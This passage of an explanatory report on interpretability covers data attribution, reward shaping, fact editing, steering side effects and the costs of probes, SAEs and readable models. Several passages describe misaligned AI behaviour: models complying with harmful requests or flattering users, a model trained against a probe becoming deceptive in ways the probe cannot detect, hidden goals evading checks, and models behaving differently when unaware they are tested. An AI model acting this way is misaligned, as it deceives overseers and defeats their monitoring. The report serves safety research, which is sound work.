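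The scores do identify examples that matter more, but five points is a poor repair. Training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it. When every example produces the same fault, removing a small group of them won't repair the model, and a developer would do better to discard the whole dataset.

Tracing is more useful when the bad examples are a minority in data worth keeping. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to refuse harmful requests, but a later stage of training partly undid this. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied when asked for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but still refused when the same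 request had no word limit.

The later stage used preference data, in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri computed the average difference $b$ between the activations for the new, harmful answers and those for the old refusals. They then scored each of the 378,000 training examples by

$$\text{score}_i=\cos\bigl(b,\;h_i^{\text{preferred}}-h_i^{\text{rejected}}\bigr)$$

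where $h$ is the average activation over an answer. The cosine is close to 1 if preferring one answer over the other pushes the model in the same direction as the fault. In the examples with the highest scores, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels seemed to be the wrong way round. The researchers tried three repairs, training the model again each time:

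| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-scoring examples | 63% |
| Swap their preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove the answers written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the examples did not harm the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, and did not cause needless refusals. Swapping the labels slightly reduced its mathematics score. When the researchers removed 30,000 examples, the activation method beat both a gradient-based method and a language model that judged how toxic the examples were, but both alternatives did better when only a few were removed. This is good evidence that a diagnosis can guide a repair, because the diagnosis identified a specific mistake in the data, and correcting that mistake worked better than deleting the affected examples.

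*Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) reports a similar success with ordinary chat data. Training on the full dataset made a model better at following instructions but also slightly more harmful. Training on only the "safest" 5 per cent, chosen with a vector for the unwanted trait, made it just as good at following instructions, with a much lower score for "evil" answers. *TAME* (2026) looks for the individual tokens in training answers that carry the harmful signal and masks them.

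### Changing what the training rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such problems before training. They used an SAE to compare the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and predicted which groups of features training would strengthen. When they trained a model on the data, the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes. They correctly predicted that the model would comply with more unsafe requests.

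They could then change the training to prevent this. Their most successful method for the problem was reward shaping:

$$r'=r-\lambda s$$

Developers can subtract a penalty $\lambda s$ from the original reward $r$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer with a reward of 5 and a score of 2 ends up with 3, so it ranks below an answer with a reward of 4 and a score of 0. The score can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a steering vector. Developers can also reverse the sign of the penalty to encourage a concept, such as refusing dangerous requests.

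Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It could add more of the desired behaviour than the data contained, whereas filtering could only remove bad examples.

Behaviours that were rare or mixed up with others were much harder to change. The audit had found that training on Dolci led models to flatter users who asked about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise the names of benchmarks, and invent links to sensitive resources. The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. After the researchers filtered out examples of the fan fiction, training still tended to strengthen that behaviour. They suspect that the model had learned it at an earlier stage and that related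 examples brought it out again. If so, knowing which examples teach a behaviour is not much help, because earlier training and related examples can still produce it after those examples are removed.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Developers would often rather not retrain a model. In the early 2020s, researchers hoped to correct a language model's factual mistakes by finding the parameters that stored a fact and rewriting them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps developers choose which parameters to edit.

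The researchers located facts with causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. A large recovery suggested that those layers carried the fact.

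For 652 facts that the model GPT-J stated correctly, they compared these results with the success of edits that replaced the fact with a false one. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing result explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added almost nothing. At the layer that editors usually chose, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there.

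Tracing may have predicted so little partly because the editing method, ROME, rarely failed. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. But this also supports Hase and colleagues' point, since a developer who can override a fact at almost any layer doesn't need to know where the model stores it. They also tried several other kinds of edit, and tracing was related to success in one, which they had designed to resemble the tracing experiment. Even there, a developer would have done better to edit the same early-to-middle layer every time than to choose one by tracing.

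More recently, researchers have mostly looked for places where an intervention will have an effect, rather than where the model stores information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose features by their estimated effect on the answer, which worked better than choosing features whose activity had changed. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. These methods make locating a cause more useful for repair, but they do not overturn the 2023 result about facts.

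### Steering against prompting

Results on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, were also disappointing for steering. According to Orgad and colleagues, they showed that prompting and fine-tuning often control language models better than interpretability methods do. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* adds that SAEs did worse on it than even simple baselines. A developer who wants a chatbot to write more formally should probably try prompting first.

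Steering has improved since then. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports a search for features that had become less active in the misaligned models. The strongest was associated with the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons, which need no extra training or labelled examples, could steer open models about as well as trained steering methods. That makes steering easier, but matching other steering methods is a weaker result than outperforming a prompt.

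Bhalla and colleagues found that reward shaping with an interpretability score consistently helped to restore refusals, while inoculation prompting did not. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so that the model learns to behave that way only when told to. An interpretability signal may therefore be more useful for guiding what a model learns than for controlling it afterwards.

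Steering also remains useful when a developer wants to study a condition that is hard to produce with an instruction. For example, Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested, and they could hardly rely on telling it that it wasn't.

### What else steering changes

A steering vector affects everything that depends on the activations it alters. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of their steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, a rate that is acceptable in an experiment but too high for a product. Steering with the assistant feature kept incoherence below 1 per cent, but OpenAI notes that every other feature that reduced misalignment also increased incoherence.

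Steering a feature can also change behaviour that has little to do with the feature's name. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in four tests of GPT-4o, without steering and when Wang and colleagues steered it towards the toxic persona or a feature for sarcasm and satire.

| Behaviour | No steering | Toxic persona | Sarcasm and satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending something illegal | 0 | 54 | 43 |
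| Inventing facts | 0 | 16 | 81 |
| Writing insecure code | 8 | 36 | 67 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 59 |

These figures show that a developer can't predict the effects of steering from a feature's label, since few people would expect a satire feature to produce insecure code. The figures come from strengthening harmful features, so they don't measure how much damage weakening the same features would do. The false confessions in AuditBench are another example of steering effects that a label doesn't predict.

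The trade-off is worse when the fault is rare. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 1,000, and steering removes it but makes one answer in 100 incoherent. Over 100,000 answers, steering prevents 100 bad ones and spoils about 1,000. This may be worthwhile if the model was giving people help with building weapons, but not if it was occasionally replying in Russian. The developer could instead steer only when a probe detects a risky conversation. If the probe flags 2 per cent of conversations, steering spoils about 20 answers instead of 1,000, but faults the probe misses still occur.

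Changes to training can have side effects too. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less bold type, it often also used fewer tables and emojis. Methods based on SAE features were more precise but removed less of the formatting overall. A very large penalty on sycophancy left it at about its level before preference training and began to reduce the model's general ability.

### Training against the signal

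Reward shaping has a further risk, because it trains a model to get a low score from the tool that detects the fault. Suppose the tool's score is

$$s=u+e$$

where $u$ is the true strength of the unwanted behaviour and $e$ is the tool's error. Training can lower $s$ by reducing $u$, which is what the developer wants. It can also make $e$ negative, by changing the activations so that the tool no longer recognises behaviour that is still there. The reward is the same in both cases. A developer who penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception might end up with an honest model, or with a deceptive one that the probe can't detect.

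Bhalla and colleagues saw a related effect when they steered a model towards refusal during training. Afterwards, the same steering vector had less influence. A vector recomputed from the newly trained model was also weaker than normal, but by a smaller amount. The training had changed the model's internal signal as well as its behaviour. Steering on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones preserved the signal better.

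Supporters of such training reply that developers can reserve some tools for checking the model. They might train against one probe and then check the model with a different probe, an SAE and ordinary tests of behaviour. If the training probe no longer finds the fault but another tool does, the model has probably learned to evade the probe. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, standard safety tests confirmed that the models trained with reward shaping refused more harmful requests.

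Such a check is weaker for a hidden goal, which may not appear in any test of behaviour. The held-out tools then have to detect the goal in a different way from the training probe, or the same change in the activations could hide the goal from all of them. Developers also must not keep adjusting the training until the held-out tools give a good result, because that gradually makes the tools part of the training.

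Interpretability can also show that a repair only looks successful. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and judge the methods by whether the model can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

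## What interpretability costs in computing, labour and accuracy

Most of the diagnoses and repairs described so far relied on a tool that someone had to train, run and interpret. The costs of these tools vary by several orders of magnitude. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a chatbot, while describing a single long transcript with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) can cost more than $100. Readable models take little work to explain, but they can lose some accuracy or cost far more to train.

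### Explaining a single decision

LIME and SHAP run the model many times for each explanation. LIME typically uses a few thousand runs, which take moments for a small loan model but would take a lot of computing for a chatbot. A saliency map needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Exact Shapley values cost the most. The formula considers every possible group of features, and 30 features form

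$$2^{30}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

groups. A bank whose model can score a million applications a second would need about 18 minutes to explain one decision. If it compared the applicant with 100 reference applicants instead of one, it would need about 30 hours.

Sampling avoids most of this work. The program picks a random order of the features, changes them one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and records what each change adds to the score. One order takes 31 runs and gives one estimate for each of the 30 features. The program repeats this for $m$ random orders and takes the average, whose typical error is

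$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ measures how much a feature's contribution varies between orders. In the loan model from earlier, a steady income adds 20 points in one order and 50 in the other, so $s$ is 15. After 100 random orders, the estimate of 35 points would typically be off by about 1.5. Halving that error takes four times as many orders, but even 1,000 orders for 30 features need only 31,000 runs, or about a thirtieth of a second on the bank's model. The drawback is that two runs of the program give slightly different numbers. This matters if two features are nearly tied and the bank has to tell the applicant which one counted most.

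For models made of decision trees, Lundberg, Lee and a colleague published an algorithm in 2018, TreeSHAP, that needs no sampling. A tree six questions deep uses at most six features on the way to any answer, so the other 24 can't affect that answer. The algorithm goes down each branch once and keeps count of how many groups of each size would have led there, instead of trying the groups separately. The score of a boosted-tree model is the sum of its trees' outputs, and its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' own values. The work therefore grows roughly as

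$$T\,L\,D^2$$

for $T$ trees with $L$ end points each and a depth of $D$. With 500 trees, 64 end points and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million small steps, compared with a billion runs of the whole model. Neural networks don't have this structure, so their users have to sample or approximate in some other way.

### Training SAEs and NLAs

Tools for large models often take a lot of computing and storage to build. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 2 models. Its developers used more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3 took, and they stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations. They needed so many SAEs because each one covers a single place in a single model. For the same reason, a company that releases a new model has to train new SAEs or adapt the old ones.

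NLAs are expensive to train and run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1,700, which a university could afford. But the cost rises with the size of the model under study, and the researchers warn that it may be prohibitive for the largest models.

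Running the NLA is the bigger obstacle. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens. That would cost $125 at $25 per million, a recent price for Claude Opus output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens, although those in their audits often are. They think SAEs and probes, unlike NLAs, might need little enough compute to run on every token while a model is in training.

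Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prepared some activation oracles with a simple exercise, in which a model receives an activation and learns to reproduce the words that came just before it. These oracles took less computing to make than ones that started from a trained NLA, and often did about as well.

### Simple probes against SAEs

A tool that takes more computing or labour may still be worth using if it does something a simpler one can't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this was true of SAEs by trying to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts that used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on new datasets with tricks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to list synonyms for the key words in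 a dangerous question.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new data. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe that can use only a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new data. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when the researchers trained them on activations that an SAE had reconstructed, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

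The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probes, since they might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could identify such accidental patterns about as well. Their early results had been more favourable to SAEs, but according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the advantage was not consistent once they compared SAEs with strong alternatives.

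Samuel Marks, who ran the auditing game at Anthropic, doubts that this is a fair test of SAEs. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes, because nothing guarantees that a classifier works better when it uses fewer concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the Google researchers, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Both still think SAEs are useful for suggesting hypotheses. The result is therefore strong evidence against using an SAE when the developer has labelled examples of the problem, but much weaker evidence against using one for problems that nobody has thought to label.

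The probe has the best ratio of benefit to cost, but on Marks's view it explains very little. A developer who uses a probe only to sort prompts never learns what the probe responds to, so Marks would not count its success as a success for interpretability.

### Probes in production

A company can monitor its chatbot with a second language model that reads every conversation, but this may double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference for Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads all 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each, needs about

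$$2\times46\times4096\approx377{,}000$$

arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe's low compute requirements are of little use if it fails on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties Google had building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual design scores every token and averages the scores, which works on short prompts but not on a long one that is mostly harmless code. If 100 tokens of an attack score +4 each and the other 99,900 score −1 each, the average is about −1, so the probe lets the prompt through.

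The researchers instead averaged the scores within short windows of ten tokens and used the highest result, which in this example is +4. But looking for a maximum gives a long harmless document many chances to trigger a false alarm. One of their designs caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. The version they selected was much better balanced:

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
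|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Plain averaging probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The weighted error combines these tests with several others. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless. By this measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the weighting obscures the fact that the probe missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent.

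Kramár and colleagues got the best results by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. A probe trained directly on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38 per cent but was 22 times as expensive to train. A better design trained only on short prompts reached 2.53 per cent. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

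Anthropic's system has a similar structure. A probe checks every exchange with the chatbot and sends suspicious ones to a language model trained for this task. If the probe costs $c_p$ per exchange, the language model costs $c_m$, and the probe passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

$$C=c_p+e\,c_m$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, $e$ was about 5.5 per cent. Since $c_p$ is close to zero, the system used about an eighteenth as much computing as sending everything to the language model. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving over an earlier design that sent everything to a language model. Part of this saving came from replacing the single model with two stages, a model that needs little computing followed by a better one. Together with other improvements, this cut computing by a factor of 5.4, and the version with the probe cut it by a further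 factor of eight.

The system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000. This was fewer than Anthropic's previous generation of safeguards, which refused 0.073 per cent in the same comparison. It was slightly more than the 0.038 per cent refused by the design that needed more computing.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believe a network's own neurons mix too many concepts to interpret. Several findings from October and November 2026 cast doubt on this belief. If they hold up, developers may not need to train SAEs, which is expensive.

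Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's design and weak tools, rather than to superposition. After later improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In a companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

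In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's computation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, which explains why it was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one whose answer was John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They found that changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons were related to the fact.

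This means neurons take less work to prepare than SAE features, but not necessarily less work to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons a model needs come from one model. Switching off all but the 320 most active of that model's 4,096 neurons on each token made its predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many on each token. A complete account of its answer would therefore require far more reading, even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

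Neurons also don't replace probes. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons are most attractive when a developer has no labelled examples and doesn't have the resources for an SAE.

### Hours of skilled work

Researchers' labour generally doesn't get cheaper over time, as computing does. When Anthropic (2025) introduced attribution graphs, its researchers said that understanding one took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a useful explanation takes an average of 12 hours of skilled work. A company could spend that long on a serious incident, but not on each of thousands of ordinary errors.

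Automation has changed this for some questions. CHIVE, the system that investigates odd behaviour by editing prompts, runs 5 to 15 experiments per investigation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a complete investigation costs $1 to $2 with Claude Opus and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper open model. A developer could investigate 1,000 strange answers for $2,000 or less.

However, the two kinds of investigation answer different questions. CHIVE shows that renaming two numbers in a program removes an error, but not how the network arrives at the error. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably partly wrong or omit an important cause, although the results of the individual experiments are reliable. An engineer who plans to act on an explanation still has to read those results.

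Tools that need less computing still need labour. Someone has to collect and label examples to train a probe, and in specialised fields this takes experts. Google, for example, had cybersecurity specialists select and label many of its prompts. Doctors have to review the curves of an additive model before a hospital can use it. Explanations also take time to read. If a loan officer spends 20 seconds on each one, 500 applications take almost three extra hours.

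### Accuracy on tables of data

LIME, SHAP and probes don't change the model, so they don't make it less accurate. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one could reduce accuracy.

Interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on tabular data. In the pneumonia case, an additive model even did slightly better than boosted trees. In a 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds of model, including boosted trees, on 20 datasets. They trained the models with many settings, 68,500 runs in all, so that careless tuning would not put any method at a disadvantage. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on such data.

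Additive models built from single-feature curves and pairwise terms can't represent an effect that depends on three features together, whereas boosted trees can. Suppose a loan goes bad exactly when an odd number of three warning signs are present, and each sign is independently present in half of all applications. Knowing any two of the signs doesn't help predict the outcome, so an additive model with pairs can only guess, but a decision tree with three levels of splits could get every case right. Real data rarely contain an effect this extreme, but some contain weaker effects of this kind.

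A bank can't infer the difference in accuracy on its own data from an average over 20 datasets. If the readable model is one percentage point less accurate, the bank makes 1,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. Both kinds of model train quickly on a table of this size, so the bank can measure the difference before it chooses.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, the partly readable kind of neural network mentioned earlier, computes its answer in two stages:

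$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The network estimates a list of concepts from an image of a knee, such as how narrow the joint space has become and whether there are bone spurs. A simpler model then grades the severity of the arthritis from that list alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that entry, and the simpler model will recalculate the grade.

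Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models in 2020. On knee X-rays, the models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On a task of telling 200 bird species apart, the ordinary network was wrong about 17 per cent of the time and the bottleneck models 20 to 24 per cent. The bottleneck models became considerably more accurate when people corrected their mistaken concepts, so a hospital with experts on hand might recover any lost accuracy.

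Labelling is the larger burden, because the training pictures need a label for every concept as well as for the final answer. If the list of concepts leaves out something that matters, $f$ can't use it. If the designers train both stages together to avoid this, the network may encode the missing information in the concept scores. It could, for instance, learn to give bone spurs a score of 0.91 instead of 0.93 when it detects some unrelated sign of disease. This makes the model more accurate, but the bone spur score no longer measures only bone spurs.

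### Readable language models

Language models lose much more when people design them to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI to predict computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 parameters were nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them.

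To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without harming its performance. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

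A second circuit computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging over all the text so far. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Testers might not have thought to try this without knowing how the circuit worked. Very long lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

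These explanations are unusually complete, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also spent about a day explaining each of three circuits by hand, even though the networks were small and they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

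They see more promise in using sparse models for research. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, or to train one alongside an ordinary model to explain a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero parameters one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

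The start-up Guide Labs took a less drastic approach with Steerling-8B, a language model released in February 2026 that works somewhat like a concept bottleneck. The model passes its computation through about 33,000 concepts that people or other models labelled in advance and about 100,000 more that it found during training. A further channel carries whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs says that the concepts account for more than 84 per cent of what determines each token, and that the model performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data.

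If those figures hold up, this design makes a model readable with a much smaller penalty than sparse parameters do. But eight billion parameters is small by current standards, and the channel for everything else could contain what an auditor is looking for. Someone also has to interpret the concepts that the model learned on its own, just as with SAE features.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by what a user needs and what they cost. "None" in the fourth column means the method leaves the model's answers unchanged.

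| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Effect on accuracy | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of runs per decision, but much less for SHAP on trees | None | Showing developers a suspicious feature |
| Saliency maps | Parameters | One pass forwards and one backwards | None | Spotting a visible shortcut, such as a tag |
| Counterfactual explanations | Inputs and outputs | From a few runs to a long search | None | Telling people what would have changed a decision |
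| Automated prompt edits | Inputs and outputs | $1 to $2 per investigation | None | Finding which part of a prompt causes a behaviour |
| Additive models | Control of training | Experts' time to check the curves | Usually little or no loss on tables | Serious decisions based on a few meaningful features |
| Concept bottleneck models | Control of training | Labels for every concept | From no loss to several points | Tasks where an expert can correct the concepts |
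| Probes | Activations | Labelled examples, then almost nothing | None | Constant monitoring for a known problem |
| Steering | Ability to change activations | Little computing | Can spoil other answers | Testing a model under conditions that are hard to create with a prompt |
| SAEs | Activations | Heavy training for each model | None | Exploring data or behaviour without a hypothesis |
| Single neurons | Activations and parameters | No extra training, but many neurons to read | None | Exploring a model without labelled examples |
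| Attribution graphs | Activations and parameters | Hours of work per prompt | None | Studying one short prompt closely |
| NLAs | Activations and parameters | Heavy training, then about 500 tokens per activation | None | Suggesting causes to test in other ways |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Control of training | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing | Far below the best models for the same money | Research on small circuits |
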